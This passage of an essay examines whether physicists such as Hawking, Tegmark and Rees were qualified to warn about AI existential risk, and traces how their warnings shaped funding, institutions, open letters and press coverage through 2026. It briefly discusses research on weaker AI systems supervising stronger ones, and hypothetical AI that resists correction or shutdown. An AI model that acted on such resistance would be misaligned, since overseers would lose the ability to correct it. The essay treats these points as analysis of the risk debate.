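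Satta argued that such a disclaimer is not enough in a courtroom, citing the case of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. Under Texas law, attempted murder required an act that could have killed the guard, but saliva does not transmit HIV. The prosecution's "experts on HIV" included a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, who both testified that the guard could have caught HIV. The jury convicted Weeks, and his appeals failed. Satta concluded that expert witnesses should make no claims outside their field.

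An outside expert's opinion is less dangerous in a newspaper than in court because readers can look elsewhere and don't have to reach a verdict, but op-ed writers don't face cross-examination.

### Whose question is it?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) drew the boundary in a different place. They are sociologists, and they based their categories partly on years spent among scientists. A person with contributory expertise can add to a field's research. A person with interactional expertise can have interesting conversations with its researchers but can't do their work. A sociologist who studies physicists for long enough may gain interactional expertise but seldom contributory expertise. In 2014 Tegmark could perhaps claim interactional expertise in AI, but Hawking had given little sign of it.

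Collins and Evans also described referred expertise, which comes from having contributed to a related field. The head of a large physics project may never have built a detector of the kind the project uses, but knows from other work what building one involves. Collins and Evans rejected any similar claim that eminent scientists might make about science in general. They argued that on a technical question outside their specialism, scientists have "nothing special to offer" and belong with ordinary citizens. Such scientists may even be overconfident, because they hear a simplified version of the debate and become certain sooner than specialists, who hear every counter-argument. The op-ed's confidence in Good's conjecture is a small example.

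All this supports the "not an AI expert" objection, but the same reasoning also applies to many of the people who made it. Collins and Evans judge expertise by experience of the particular question and give very little weight to certificates. Their main example is a group of sheep farmers in Cumbria whose hills received radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there, and government scientists were wrong to ignore them. A researcher who has spent twenty years teaching computers to recognise faces is an expert on that, but may be closer to an ordinary citizen than to a specialist when judging whether a superintelligent system would resist correction.

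The specialists on that question in 2014 were a few people such as Bostrom and Omohundro. They lacked the kind of experience the sheep farmers had, because the farmers had worked with sheep for years and nobody had ever observed a superintelligence. Collins and Evans accepted that a person can be highly skilled in a subject, such as astrology, that has nothing to contribute to technical decisions, but they said they had almost nothing to offer on how to tell such subjects from sound ones. In 2014 people disagreed about exactly this, with some regarding the study of AI risk as a young science and others regarding it as a pseudoscience like astrology.

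No existing field covers the whole question. Machine-learning researchers know most about how present systems learn and what they can't yet do. Philosophers and decision theorists can also help judge whether a system would have reason to resist being switched off. Computer-security specialists know more about confining hostile software, and economists and political scientists know more about whether rival companies would cut corners. A complete answer also requires forecasting, which is a separate skill.

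People who build a technology don't always forecast it well. Sumner gave the example of David Deutsch, the physicist whose 1985 paper founded the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch later watched experimenters in his own university's basement manipulate a single calcium atom, a possible part for a quantum computer, and said it was "something I totally assumed would never happen."

The space shuttle is an example on the other side. Before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers were forecasting the behaviour of a machine they had built and tested, whereas Deutsch had to guess what other people would invent. A forecast about superintelligence is much more like Deutsch's, because nobody has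 built a superintelligence and the outcome also depends on what companies and governments decide.

So an AI researcher's opinion on existential risk should count for more than a physicist's, but the difference should be smaller than the objectors assumed. It counts most on what current systems can do and least on what goals a system unlike any current one would have.

### Four signatures: an illustration

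Even if one outsider's endorsement is weak evidence, several together might be strong evidence, depending on how independent they are of each other. The following numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of the actual risk.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that AI poses a serious existential risk, which is odds of 1 to 99. Four eminent people then say that it does, and each is three times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If their endorsements are independent, each one multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of 3. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which gives 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%.

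If all four read the same book and simply believed it, they provide only one piece of evidence. The odds then rise only to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

Goldman proved that if Y endorses a claim after X has, Y's endorsement adds evidence for the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who always agrees with X therefore adds no evidence, and neither does someone who agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right.

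Real people usually fall in between. Suppose each of the last three has a 90% chance of agreeing with the first if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, and the reader ends up with about a 9% probability that the claim is true.

The op-ed's authors were far from independent of one another. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the same advisory board in Cambridge, and the article began as a project of Tegmark's institute. Its authors also drew on the same few thinkers, chiefly Good, Omohundro and Bostrom.

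But they weren't just repeating each other. Hawking's worry dated from 2001, before Omohundro's paper appeared, and Wilczek soon published his own argument about military AI. Goldman pointed out that someone who learns of an idea from another person can still add evidence by checking it for flaws and finding none. Russell was the author best placed to do that, so his signature should have counted for more with readers than the other three combined.

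Tegmark also chose whom to ask, and he didn't record whether anybody refused. Anyone can probably find four distinguished names for a cause, whether or not it is sound. This selection lowers the likelihood ratio of every signature. On the numbers above, the op-ed's authority was worth closer to 3% than 45%.

Dismissals also count as evidence. If an independent sceptic is three times as likely to dismiss the danger when it isn't real as when it is, each dismissal cancels one equally strong endorsement. A reader who counts only the endorsements will end up worried whether or not the danger is real.

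### How certain a dismissal has to be

For some purposes the difference between 3% and 45% hardly matters, as the philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about public arguments over risk. He started from the rule in ordinary safety work that the worse a possible failure is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this rule that scientists would know as well as "Correlation is not causation."

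Price and Rees both helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Price was its academic director. Price also thanked Rees for comments on the essay. Price therefore had a stake in people taking such risks seriously, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to reject it.

Hospitals and courts already weigh mistakes in the way Price described. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one is so much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse. For AI, Price suggested commercial aviation as a very rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight, and he thought a risk to the whole species should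 be no higher than that.

Someone who says the danger from AI deserves attention needs only to show that it isn't negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be almost certain that it is. Price was criticising a *Nature* editorial that had called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". He thought its editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be that sure. He extended the point to AI researchers, and recommended scepticism towards those who are too dismissive, even if they know the field.

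The obvious objection is that if the bar falls as the imagined disaster grows, a person can get a hearing for any idea by making it frightening enough. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 on the shuttle, with seven lives at stake. Eight billion lives are over a billion times as many, so by the same standard the acceptable risk for a disaster that killed everyone would be around 1 in 100 trillion. The collider at Brookhaven could pass that test because of the evidence from cosmic rays, but almost nothing else could. Nobody can show that a new antibiotic or a new religion has so low a chance of causing disaster.

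The physicists who built the atomic bomb seem to have chosen a more practical limit. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, which one of Sumner's readers cited, they would have stopped if they had calculated the chance of destroying the Earth to be above three in a million. But nobody has the theory or records needed to compare the risk from superintelligence with that limit, or with Price's figure for aviation.

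Frightening arguments in favor of AI would also meet the low bar. Someone might argue, for example, that a pandemic will wipe out humanity unless AI arrives in time to stop it.

Price's rule survives these objections if people use it to decide what to investigate, not what to do. Investigating a danger takes few resources, and a small group of researchers can often show within a few years that a worry is groundless, as they did at Brookhaven. The rule is a good argument for the research proposed in the 2014 op-ed. It is a much weaker argument for the ban that Wilczek supported in 2025, because a ban has major drawbacks, and people need to know how likely the danger is to judge whether to accept them.

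Even when a warning is meant only to prompt research, there has to be some way to screen out cranks. Price's first rule for new kinds of risk was to listen to experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are", and the expert he named was Russell. His argument lowers the standard a warning must meet, but it still relies on somebody to vouch for the warning. For AI risk in 2014, a celebrated cosmologist was not the right person to do that.

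### Can an outsider become an insider?

Ballantyne's most demanding advice to trespassers was to acquire the expertise they lack, and he thought few people did. Tegmark is an exception. Around the time he was writing *Life 3.0*, he began publishing research on machine learning, which gradually replaced cosmology as his main subject.

His first well-known paper in the field was *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017), with Henry Lin and David Rolnick. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. The paper finds that networks of modest size succeed at tasks that ought to need impossibly large ones partly because the data people care about come from a world with simple, orderly physical laws. It also shows why layers help. A network with a single layer of neurons between input and output needs 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers together, which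 is over a million for twenty numbers. With more layers, the number of neurons only has to grow in proportion to n.

In *AI Feynman* (2020), Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu described a program that finds formulas in tables of data. They tested it on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and it recovered all of them, while the best earlier software had recovered 71. The program uses physicists' tricks, such as checking units and looking for symmetries. Ballantyne's sources would predict this kind of transfer, because the new task was close to the old one.

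Neither paper is about existential risk. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three younger researchers at MIT, is much closer to the subject. It estimates how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one by treating supervision as a game between the two, with ratings like those of chess players. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher, the supervisor's estimated chance of success was about one half in the most favourable of four games, and far lower in the other three.

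By Collins and Evans's test, Tegmark now has contributory expertise in machine learning, and some on the narrower question of control. Descriptions of him have changed accordingly. The Center for AI Safety was already listing him as an AI scientist in 2023, and journalists now often introduce him as an AI researcher, though nobody would have described him in either way in 2014.

Tegmark's new standing doesn't apply to the op-ed, which he wrote before any of this work. It also adds less to the case for AI risk than a new convert's opinion would. He was already convinced when he entered the field, and had founded an institute on that conviction, so most people would have expected him to stay convinced whatever he found. Hinton and Bengio are better evidence because they knew the field before they became worried. Tegmark's move does show that a physicist could learn enough machine learning to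 contribute to it within a few years, which makes the line between insiders and outsiders less fixed than the objection to Hawking implied.

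## Did the warnings bring money, researchers and institutions?

Rees helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Tegmark helped found the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area, two of the four institutes that the op-ed praised. Through these institutes they drew AI researchers into the subject and helped set up some of its first research grants. But neither they nor the other physicists had much money to give, so they depended heavily on a few rich people who were already worried about AI.

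### Borrowing Cambridge's reputation

The philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, set up CSER with Rees in 2012. Price and Tallinn had shared a taxi in Copenhagen the year before, and Tallinn had told Price how much AI worried him. Tallinn provided the centre's first funding. Rees had been writing about such dangers for ten years, but he seems to have joined this plan rather than started it.

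According to *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, a University of Cambridge page for donors, the centre's founders wanted to use a little of the university's talent, and of the reputation it had earned through science, to help make powerful technology safe. That reputation could give academic standing to a subject that had little. Hawking helped with this as an adviser. In an early profile of the centre, The Independent called him probably the most famous living scientist in the world.

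Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which held its launch event at MIT in May 2014, started in much the same way. Hawking, Rees and Wilczek joined its scientific advisory board. Hawking seems to have been an active member. In the institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, Tegmark marvels that Hawking sometimes answered emails faster than Tegmark's own graduate students. But the institute had no paid staff, and apart from Russell, few AI researchers had any connection with it.

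### Puerto Rico

That changed on the first weekend of January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tegmark and his colleagues gave people who worked in AI a much larger role in it than in the op-ed. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee, and nine of them worked in AI. The nine included all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Russell and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Tegmark was the only physicist on the committee. Hawking, Rees and Wilczek do not appear in the caption to the group photograph.

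The organisers let no journalists in, and nobody could pass on what another person had said without permission. They didn't announce the meeting until it was over, which the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* described as unusual. Researchers could therefore speculate about superintelligence without the press reporting their remarks.

The organisers also seem to have ordered the programme carefully. Participants heard overview talks on Saturday morning and discussed jobs and the economy that afternoon. On Sunday morning they discussed when someone might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave questions about machines' goals for later. The most contentious session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", came after that, with Bostrom and Elon Musk among the speakers. Participants also had two hours a day between sessions for "free play" on the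 beach. A sceptic who had come for the economics had therefore spent most of two days with the people who were worried before the contentious session began.

The meeting didn't persuade everyone. Calo, the law professor who gave the first talk, complained two years later about claims of an AI apocalypse from people with no experience in the field.

The participants' discussions led to an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and explained this in words hardly anyone could object to: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It kept the op-ed's line that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, but left out the alien analogy, the phrase "worst mistake in history" and human extinction. The research document covered topics ranging from economics and law to computer security.

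The letter's moderate wording made it easy to sign. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still want AI systems to do what people wanted. Hawking signed it, but so did many people who would never have signed the op-ed, so a signature is weak evidence of the signer's views on existential risk.

### Were they answering the critics?

The organisers knew the objection that people who worried about AI didn't work in it. Tegmark answered the Edge question soon after the meeting, and his list of ill-informed views ends with "AI worriers don't understand how computers work". He reported that when someone mentioned this claim in Puerto Rico, "the assembled AI researchers laughed hard." He was using the guest list as a reply, since nobody could blame the discussion on ignorance of computers if Norvig and the founders of DeepMind were willing to discuss the danger.

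The first item on the same list is scaremongering by journalists. That probably explains both the closed doors and the mild language.

But the credentials problem can't be the whole explanation. A month before the op-ed appeared, the people at the institute's first meeting had agreed that they wanted to make AI-safety research mainstream. Only AI researchers could do most of that research, so Tegmark would have needed them even if no critic had objected to Hawking.

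The letter's mild language worked better on researchers than on the press. Tegmark wrote that within a day journalists were calling the letter "apocalyptic". When Musk gave money for the research a few days later, The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk announced the gift on 15 January. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted the press release, in which he gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. It was appropriate for an outsider to cite the researchers, and his statement suggests that giving them the prominent role had helped attract money within two weeks.

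It is less clear that the letter changed Musk's mind. He had invested in the AI company Vicarious in March 2014, before the op-ed, partly to keep an eye on the field. That August he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He was also already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, according to CSER (2015). The letter more likely gave him a respectable public reason for something he already believed, and the institute gave him somewhere to send the money.

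The institute used the gift to fund a grant competition. It planned to give out about $6 million in a first round, mostly for technical research, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that followed the competition closely, wrote in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it found more good proposals than Musk's money could cover and added $1,186,000. It also called the competition the first formal one in the field.

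The institute announced 37 winners that July. The largest award was about $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, and the others averaged roughly $160,000 each. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, $136,000 went to a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". Three projects tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by watching their behaviour, an approach Tegmark later described in *Life 3.0*. Others dealt with economics, how to make AI systems explain their decisions, and the goals of superintelligent systems.

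The institute had to pay out Musk's gift in equal parts over three years, so it could hardly have spent its whole budget if it had funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's contribution solved this problem. The organisers also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and they capped overheads at 15%. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

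With hindsight, that was the worst gap, because deep learning produced the systems that people now worry about. A committee in 2015 could perhaps have guessed this, since deep learning was already the most exciting part of AI. But one of the winners, Paul Christiano, went on to help develop a way of training neural networks on people's judgements of their output, which companies later used to turn language models into chatbots. He might well have done this work without the grant.

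Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, but "far from clear that the majority would have." It also warned that the research might not turn out to be useful. These are the judgements of a co-funder, which disclosed that several of its staff had friends or former colleagues among the applicants and organisers. It did, however, complain that there were significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's figures had led it to expect.

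Nearly 300 applications in a few months is good evidence that researchers were willing to work on the subject once someone paid them to, but weaker evidence that the warnings had convinced them. The phrase "robust and beneficial" is broad, and some applicants must already have been doing work that fit it.

### From research to principles

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Hawking opened in October 2016. This was more than Musk's first round of grants. The centre's work was much broader than existential risk and included the effects of AI on work, law and ordinary life.

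In January 2017 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a second large meeting, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. The institute's *Our history* describes the resulting 23 Asilomar AI Principles as among the earliest and most influential of their kind. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that AI systems able to improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

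These principles went further than the Puerto Rico letter, which had called for research. Research costs a company nothing if someone else pays for it. The principles called on companies to behave in certain ways even if a competitor did not, but appointed nobody to check whether they complied.

### How much was due to the physicists?

| | What physicists and astronomers did | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
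| **CSER, 2012** | Rees co-founded it; Hawking and Tegmark advised | Tallinn |
| **Puerto Rico meeting, January 2015** | Tegmark helped to organise it | Tallinn |
| **First grants, July 2015** | Tegmark's institute ran the competition | Musk, about $6 million; Open Philanthropy, $1.186 million |
| **Leverhulme Centre, 2016** | Hawking opened it | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million |

Tallinn mattered more than Hawking in turning the warnings into funding and institutions. Without him, the Cambridge centre would have had no seed money and the Puerto Rico meeting would have needed another sponsor. Both could have gone ahead much as they did without Hawking, whose fame must have helped advocates gain access to influential people, but no grant or research post can be traced specifically to him.

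The field's growth also had other causes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, two months after the op-ed, made the full argument that the op-ed had left out. Russell had begun to speak publicly, Google had bought DeepMind, and neural networks were improving every few months. Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority in March 2015 after its own investigation, and later gave far more money to AI-safety research than Tegmark's institute had. Some money would therefore have reached the field in the mid-2010s even without the physicists' warnings.

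Tegmark has the best claim to have changed events. In 2014 he had no special knowledge of AI and no fortune, but he brought Bostrom, Musk and people from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft to a meeting in San Juan. Within two weeks, it had led to a letter and $10 million from Musk. Open Philanthropy was impressed by how quickly Tegmark and his colleagues had organised the meeting. Someone else might have held a similar one a year or two later, but by then Musk's money could have gone elsewhere. In December 2015 he helped to found OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, who had also been in San Juan.

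Tegmark contributed mostly by organising, a skill physicists aren't taught, but his profession probably helped. An MIT professor who could get a reply from Hawking could also get one from the head of an AI laboratory more easily than most people.

The Oxford part of the new joint centre shows how fragile such institutions can be. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. The university closed the institute in April 2024.

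### From asking for research to asking for a pause

For several years after Asilomar, Tegmark's institute kept funding research while campaigning mostly about weapons. Its short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) showed tiny drones hunting down individual people, a danger much closer to Wilczek's fears than to Hawking's. The following year, more than 5,000 people and organisations signed a pledge that nobody should let a machine make the decision to kill. The institute ran a second round of AI-safety grants in 2018 and started a $25 million programme on existential risks in 2021. It could afford the programme because Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins that year then worth about $665 million, more than sixty times Musk's gift.

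In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Russell, Bengio and Musk signed it, as did John Hopfield, a physicist by training whom EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* lists as the inventor of associative neural networks. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics for that work a year and a half later, so it is hard to say whether his warning came from inside or outside AI.

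The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the end of the month, but by then Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* had reported that four experts whose work the letter cited were unhappy about it, and that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. The organisers had won over the experts first in Puerto Rico, but this time some of them found out only afterwards what their research was being used to support.

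The leading companies did not pause after the letter, as Otto later noted in CyberScoop. Any company that stopped alone would have lost ground to the others. Musk announced a new AI company four months after signing. The letter did make many more people talk about the danger. That May, Rees and Tegmark both signed the shorter statement on extinction.

### The 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's next big appeal, in October 2025, had no time limit. It called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Hardin lists two winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics among the signatories, Wilczek and John Mather, who led satellite measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counts eight Nobel laureates in all. A later tally from the institute gives 134,015 signatures.

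Russell signed too, but he denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures, although the text says "prohibition". He has a point, since aircraft makers also have to show that a design is safe before anyone may fly in it, and nobody calls that a ban on aircraft. But engineers know how to show that an aircraft is safe. As long as nobody knows how to do that for superintelligence, the requirement has the same effect as a ban.

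The prominent supporters had changed as well. In 2015 the organisers needed AI researchers to show that the worry was respectable. In 2025 they still had Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders and the musician will.i.am. None of the others is an authority on AI, but that no longer mattered much, because a ban needs political support more than technical approval. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark said, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. He thought the criticism had now gone mainstream.

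Tegmark has become less careful with numbers. The institute's own poll found that 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But he announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is better and would still have supported his case.

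### A wider coalition

By March 2026 existential risk had become one item on a longer list of concerns about AI. Tegmark helped to coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose principles cover monopolies, children, privacy, addictive chatbots and legal liability as well as superintelligence. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it, including Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind who had been on the Puerto Rico committee. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, supported the declaration's spirit but added a separate statement on workers' rights.

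The declaration repeats the demand of the 2025 statement almost word for word. It is much stricter on self-improvement than the 2017 Asilomar principles, in which the institute called for strict controls on self-improving systems. The declaration opposes designing any AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve".

Tegmark's argument for all this is that companies are in a "race to replace" people, first as workers and companions and eventually as decision-makers, when they could be building tools that people control. The release for the 2025 statement included a similar argument, that AI could help with medicine and energy without anyone building superintelligence. This is attractive and may be right, but it depends on whether engineers can build a system that finds new cures without making it good at nearly everything else. The leading models of 2026 do many kinds of work, which suggests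 that a wide range of abilities tends to develop together.

The declaration's preamble also condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity. In 2014 the same movement included people who feared machine successors and people who, like Rees, didn't much mind them. Rees would find this document harder to sign than the one on extinction.

### Anthropic

Tegmark had a mixed view of the AI companies in 2026. In February he praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, after Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the Pentagon. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he said people's safety shouldn't depend on "a company's internal policy" and asked for laws instead. Some companies had once prohibited military work, and by July he was saying "Boy oh boy has that changed"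 in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

On 18 November, before Anthropic's initial public offering, he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Tegmark's own words were harsher in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where he called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" and said that it showed one face to the public and another to investors.

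The institute backed this up with Anthropic's own documents. In 2023 the company had warned that using advanced AI for AI research could make catastrophe more likely. In its filing for the share sale, it said that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 90% of its own code, and that the company might "imminently" reach its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. The company had also dropped a promise to pause development that it considered unsafe.

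This is good evidence that Anthropic was doing what it warned about, but it doesn't show that the warnings were insincere. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is going to be built anyway, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders. That position is consistent, but it is a good one only if the company does more to make the others careful than to make them hurry. The institute cites a finding by the evaluator METR that AI had made development nearly twice as fast. This counts against Anthropic, though rivals might have gone just as fast without it. The institute's evidence covers only Anthropic, so it can't show that Anthropic is the worst company.

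The institute's notice also begins by wrongly stating that "experts agree" self-improving AI will rapidly create systems nobody can control. The typical researcher in Grace's 2023 survey did not expect an intelligence explosion. Many have grown more worried since then, but LeCun and others still disagree. In 2015 Tegmark worked hard to find out what AI researchers were willing to say together, and the notice's claim is much stronger than that.

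Some of the people now on opposite sides once worked together. In 2015 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was the technical adviser who helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications for Tegmark's grants. Tallinn, who paid for the Puerto Rico meeting, was an early investor in Anthropic and still sits on the institute's board. He is not among the first signers.

The signers included Sheldon Glashow, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in Physics; the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute with Tegmark and now runs it; Kevin Costello, a mathematical physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada; and Price. Wilczek, Rees and Russell were not on the list that day. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that another signer was "Beff Jezos", the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI to advance faster. He almost certainly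 did not sign for the same reasons as Tegmark, so the list shows wide distrust of Anthropic more than agreement about extinction.

Glashow, like Hawking, is not an expert on AI. But the statement's main charge is that a company says one thing and does another, which anyone can check by reading its documents, without knowing how a neural network works.

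## Did the warnings change the press, the public or governments?

The 2014 op-ed ended with a call for everyone, not just AI researchers, to ask what could be done about the risks. It is hard to measure how many people listened, because AI was also improving quickly and appearing in more products during those years. Someone who became uneasy about AI in 2015 might have read Hawking's warning, seen a film about a robot, or worried about losing a job to a computer.

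### The case that prestige reached policy

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019), the study closest to this question, contains a chronology of public warnings made between 2014 and 2018 about AI as an existential threat. Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, calls those who gave the warnings "expanding experts", meaning people eminent in one field who speak publicly with authority on another. Galanos describes their knowledge of AI as "questionable" and is no less critical than Ballantyne, though "expanding experts" sounds more neutral than Ballantyne's term, "epistemic trespassing".

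Galanos's chronology traces how the warnings influenced one another in the press, and then their effect on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos concludes that prestigious outsiders shaped the debate while AI experts were mostly absent from it, and recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking.

Even if a government started discussing superintelligence after Hawking did, that doesn't show it did so because of him. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the same period, and AlphaGo won its Go match in March 2016, a few months before several of the official reports appeared. Separating these possible influences would require early drafts, minutes of meetings, or interviews with the officials who wrote the reports.

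For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly about their own field. Many complained that hype leads people to expect or fear more than researchers can deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly themselves when they applied for money. Bringing more AI specialists into the debate would therefore not have removed the exaggeration, though it might have changed what people exaggerated.

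The complaint that experts were missing also depends on who counts as an expert. The thesis reserves "AI specialists" for people who do the everyday technical work, such as programming. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said that Hawking and Musk had popularised doomsday scenarios "despite little to no AI programming knowledge". That is true of Hawking, but programming is a narrow test of who can judge the danger. Galanos extended the criticism to Bostrom in another talk, *AI hype and experts* (2019), describing Bostrom's book as based on "suspicious data in terms of expertise".

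Russell complicates this account because he was an AI expert by any reasonable definition and had signed the op-ed. The press had largely dropped his name, so a history that relies on press statements will tend to undercount experts. The thesis has a similar problem with Tegmark. It describes him as a supporter of Hawking's and Musk's views in 2014, but he had recruited Hawking to sign an article that his own institute was organising.

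### What newspapers printed

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots.

They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 15 cents to read each paragraph. Three workers rated each one on how optimistic it was about AI and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI systems.

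The share of New York Times articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control of it more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The number of such articles grew even more, because the newspaper was also writing about AI much more often. HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same research, reports that AI's share of all the newspaper's articles more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016.

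This is weak evidence that the warnings worked, because coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009, more than four years before the op-ed. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they point to progress in neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that held the meeting. One of the articles they quote, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. AI researchers' concern about losing control had therefore reached the front page of the New York Times before Hawking began warning about AI.

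The physicists may have added to an existing trend. "Doomsday" is among the keywords most strongly associated with AI articles in 2010–2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups", but it isn't on the lists for earlier periods. A 2015 article that Fast and Horvitz quote names Hawking and Musk as people who worry about AI. The first reason it gives, that machines will make decisions without having any morality, is quite different from Hawking's own explanation on Reddit.

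The numbers are also small. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, counting any paragraph in which at least one of the three workers saw the fear. When they tested this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that fear. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, there were fewer than 190 real mentions, or about six a year.

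Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found a similar emphasis in five major American papers from 2009 to 2018, a period that included Hawking's warnings. Business and technology were the main topics, and benefits came up more often than risks.

### Who got quoted

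Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, counted names in Canadian newspaper stories about AI from 2012 to 2021. Hawking was the most-cited critic of AI, with 71 mentions, while Bengio was named nearly 500 times. Reporters relied on Bengio and a few other AI experts, and only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, were mentioned more often.

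Canada isn't typical, since Bengio and Hinton both worked there and the government was spending more than $1 billion on AI, but British coverage had a similar slant. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined eight months of reporting by six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. Musk appeared in 12% of them, but he ran several technology companies, so many of those mentions probably had nothing to do with extinction.

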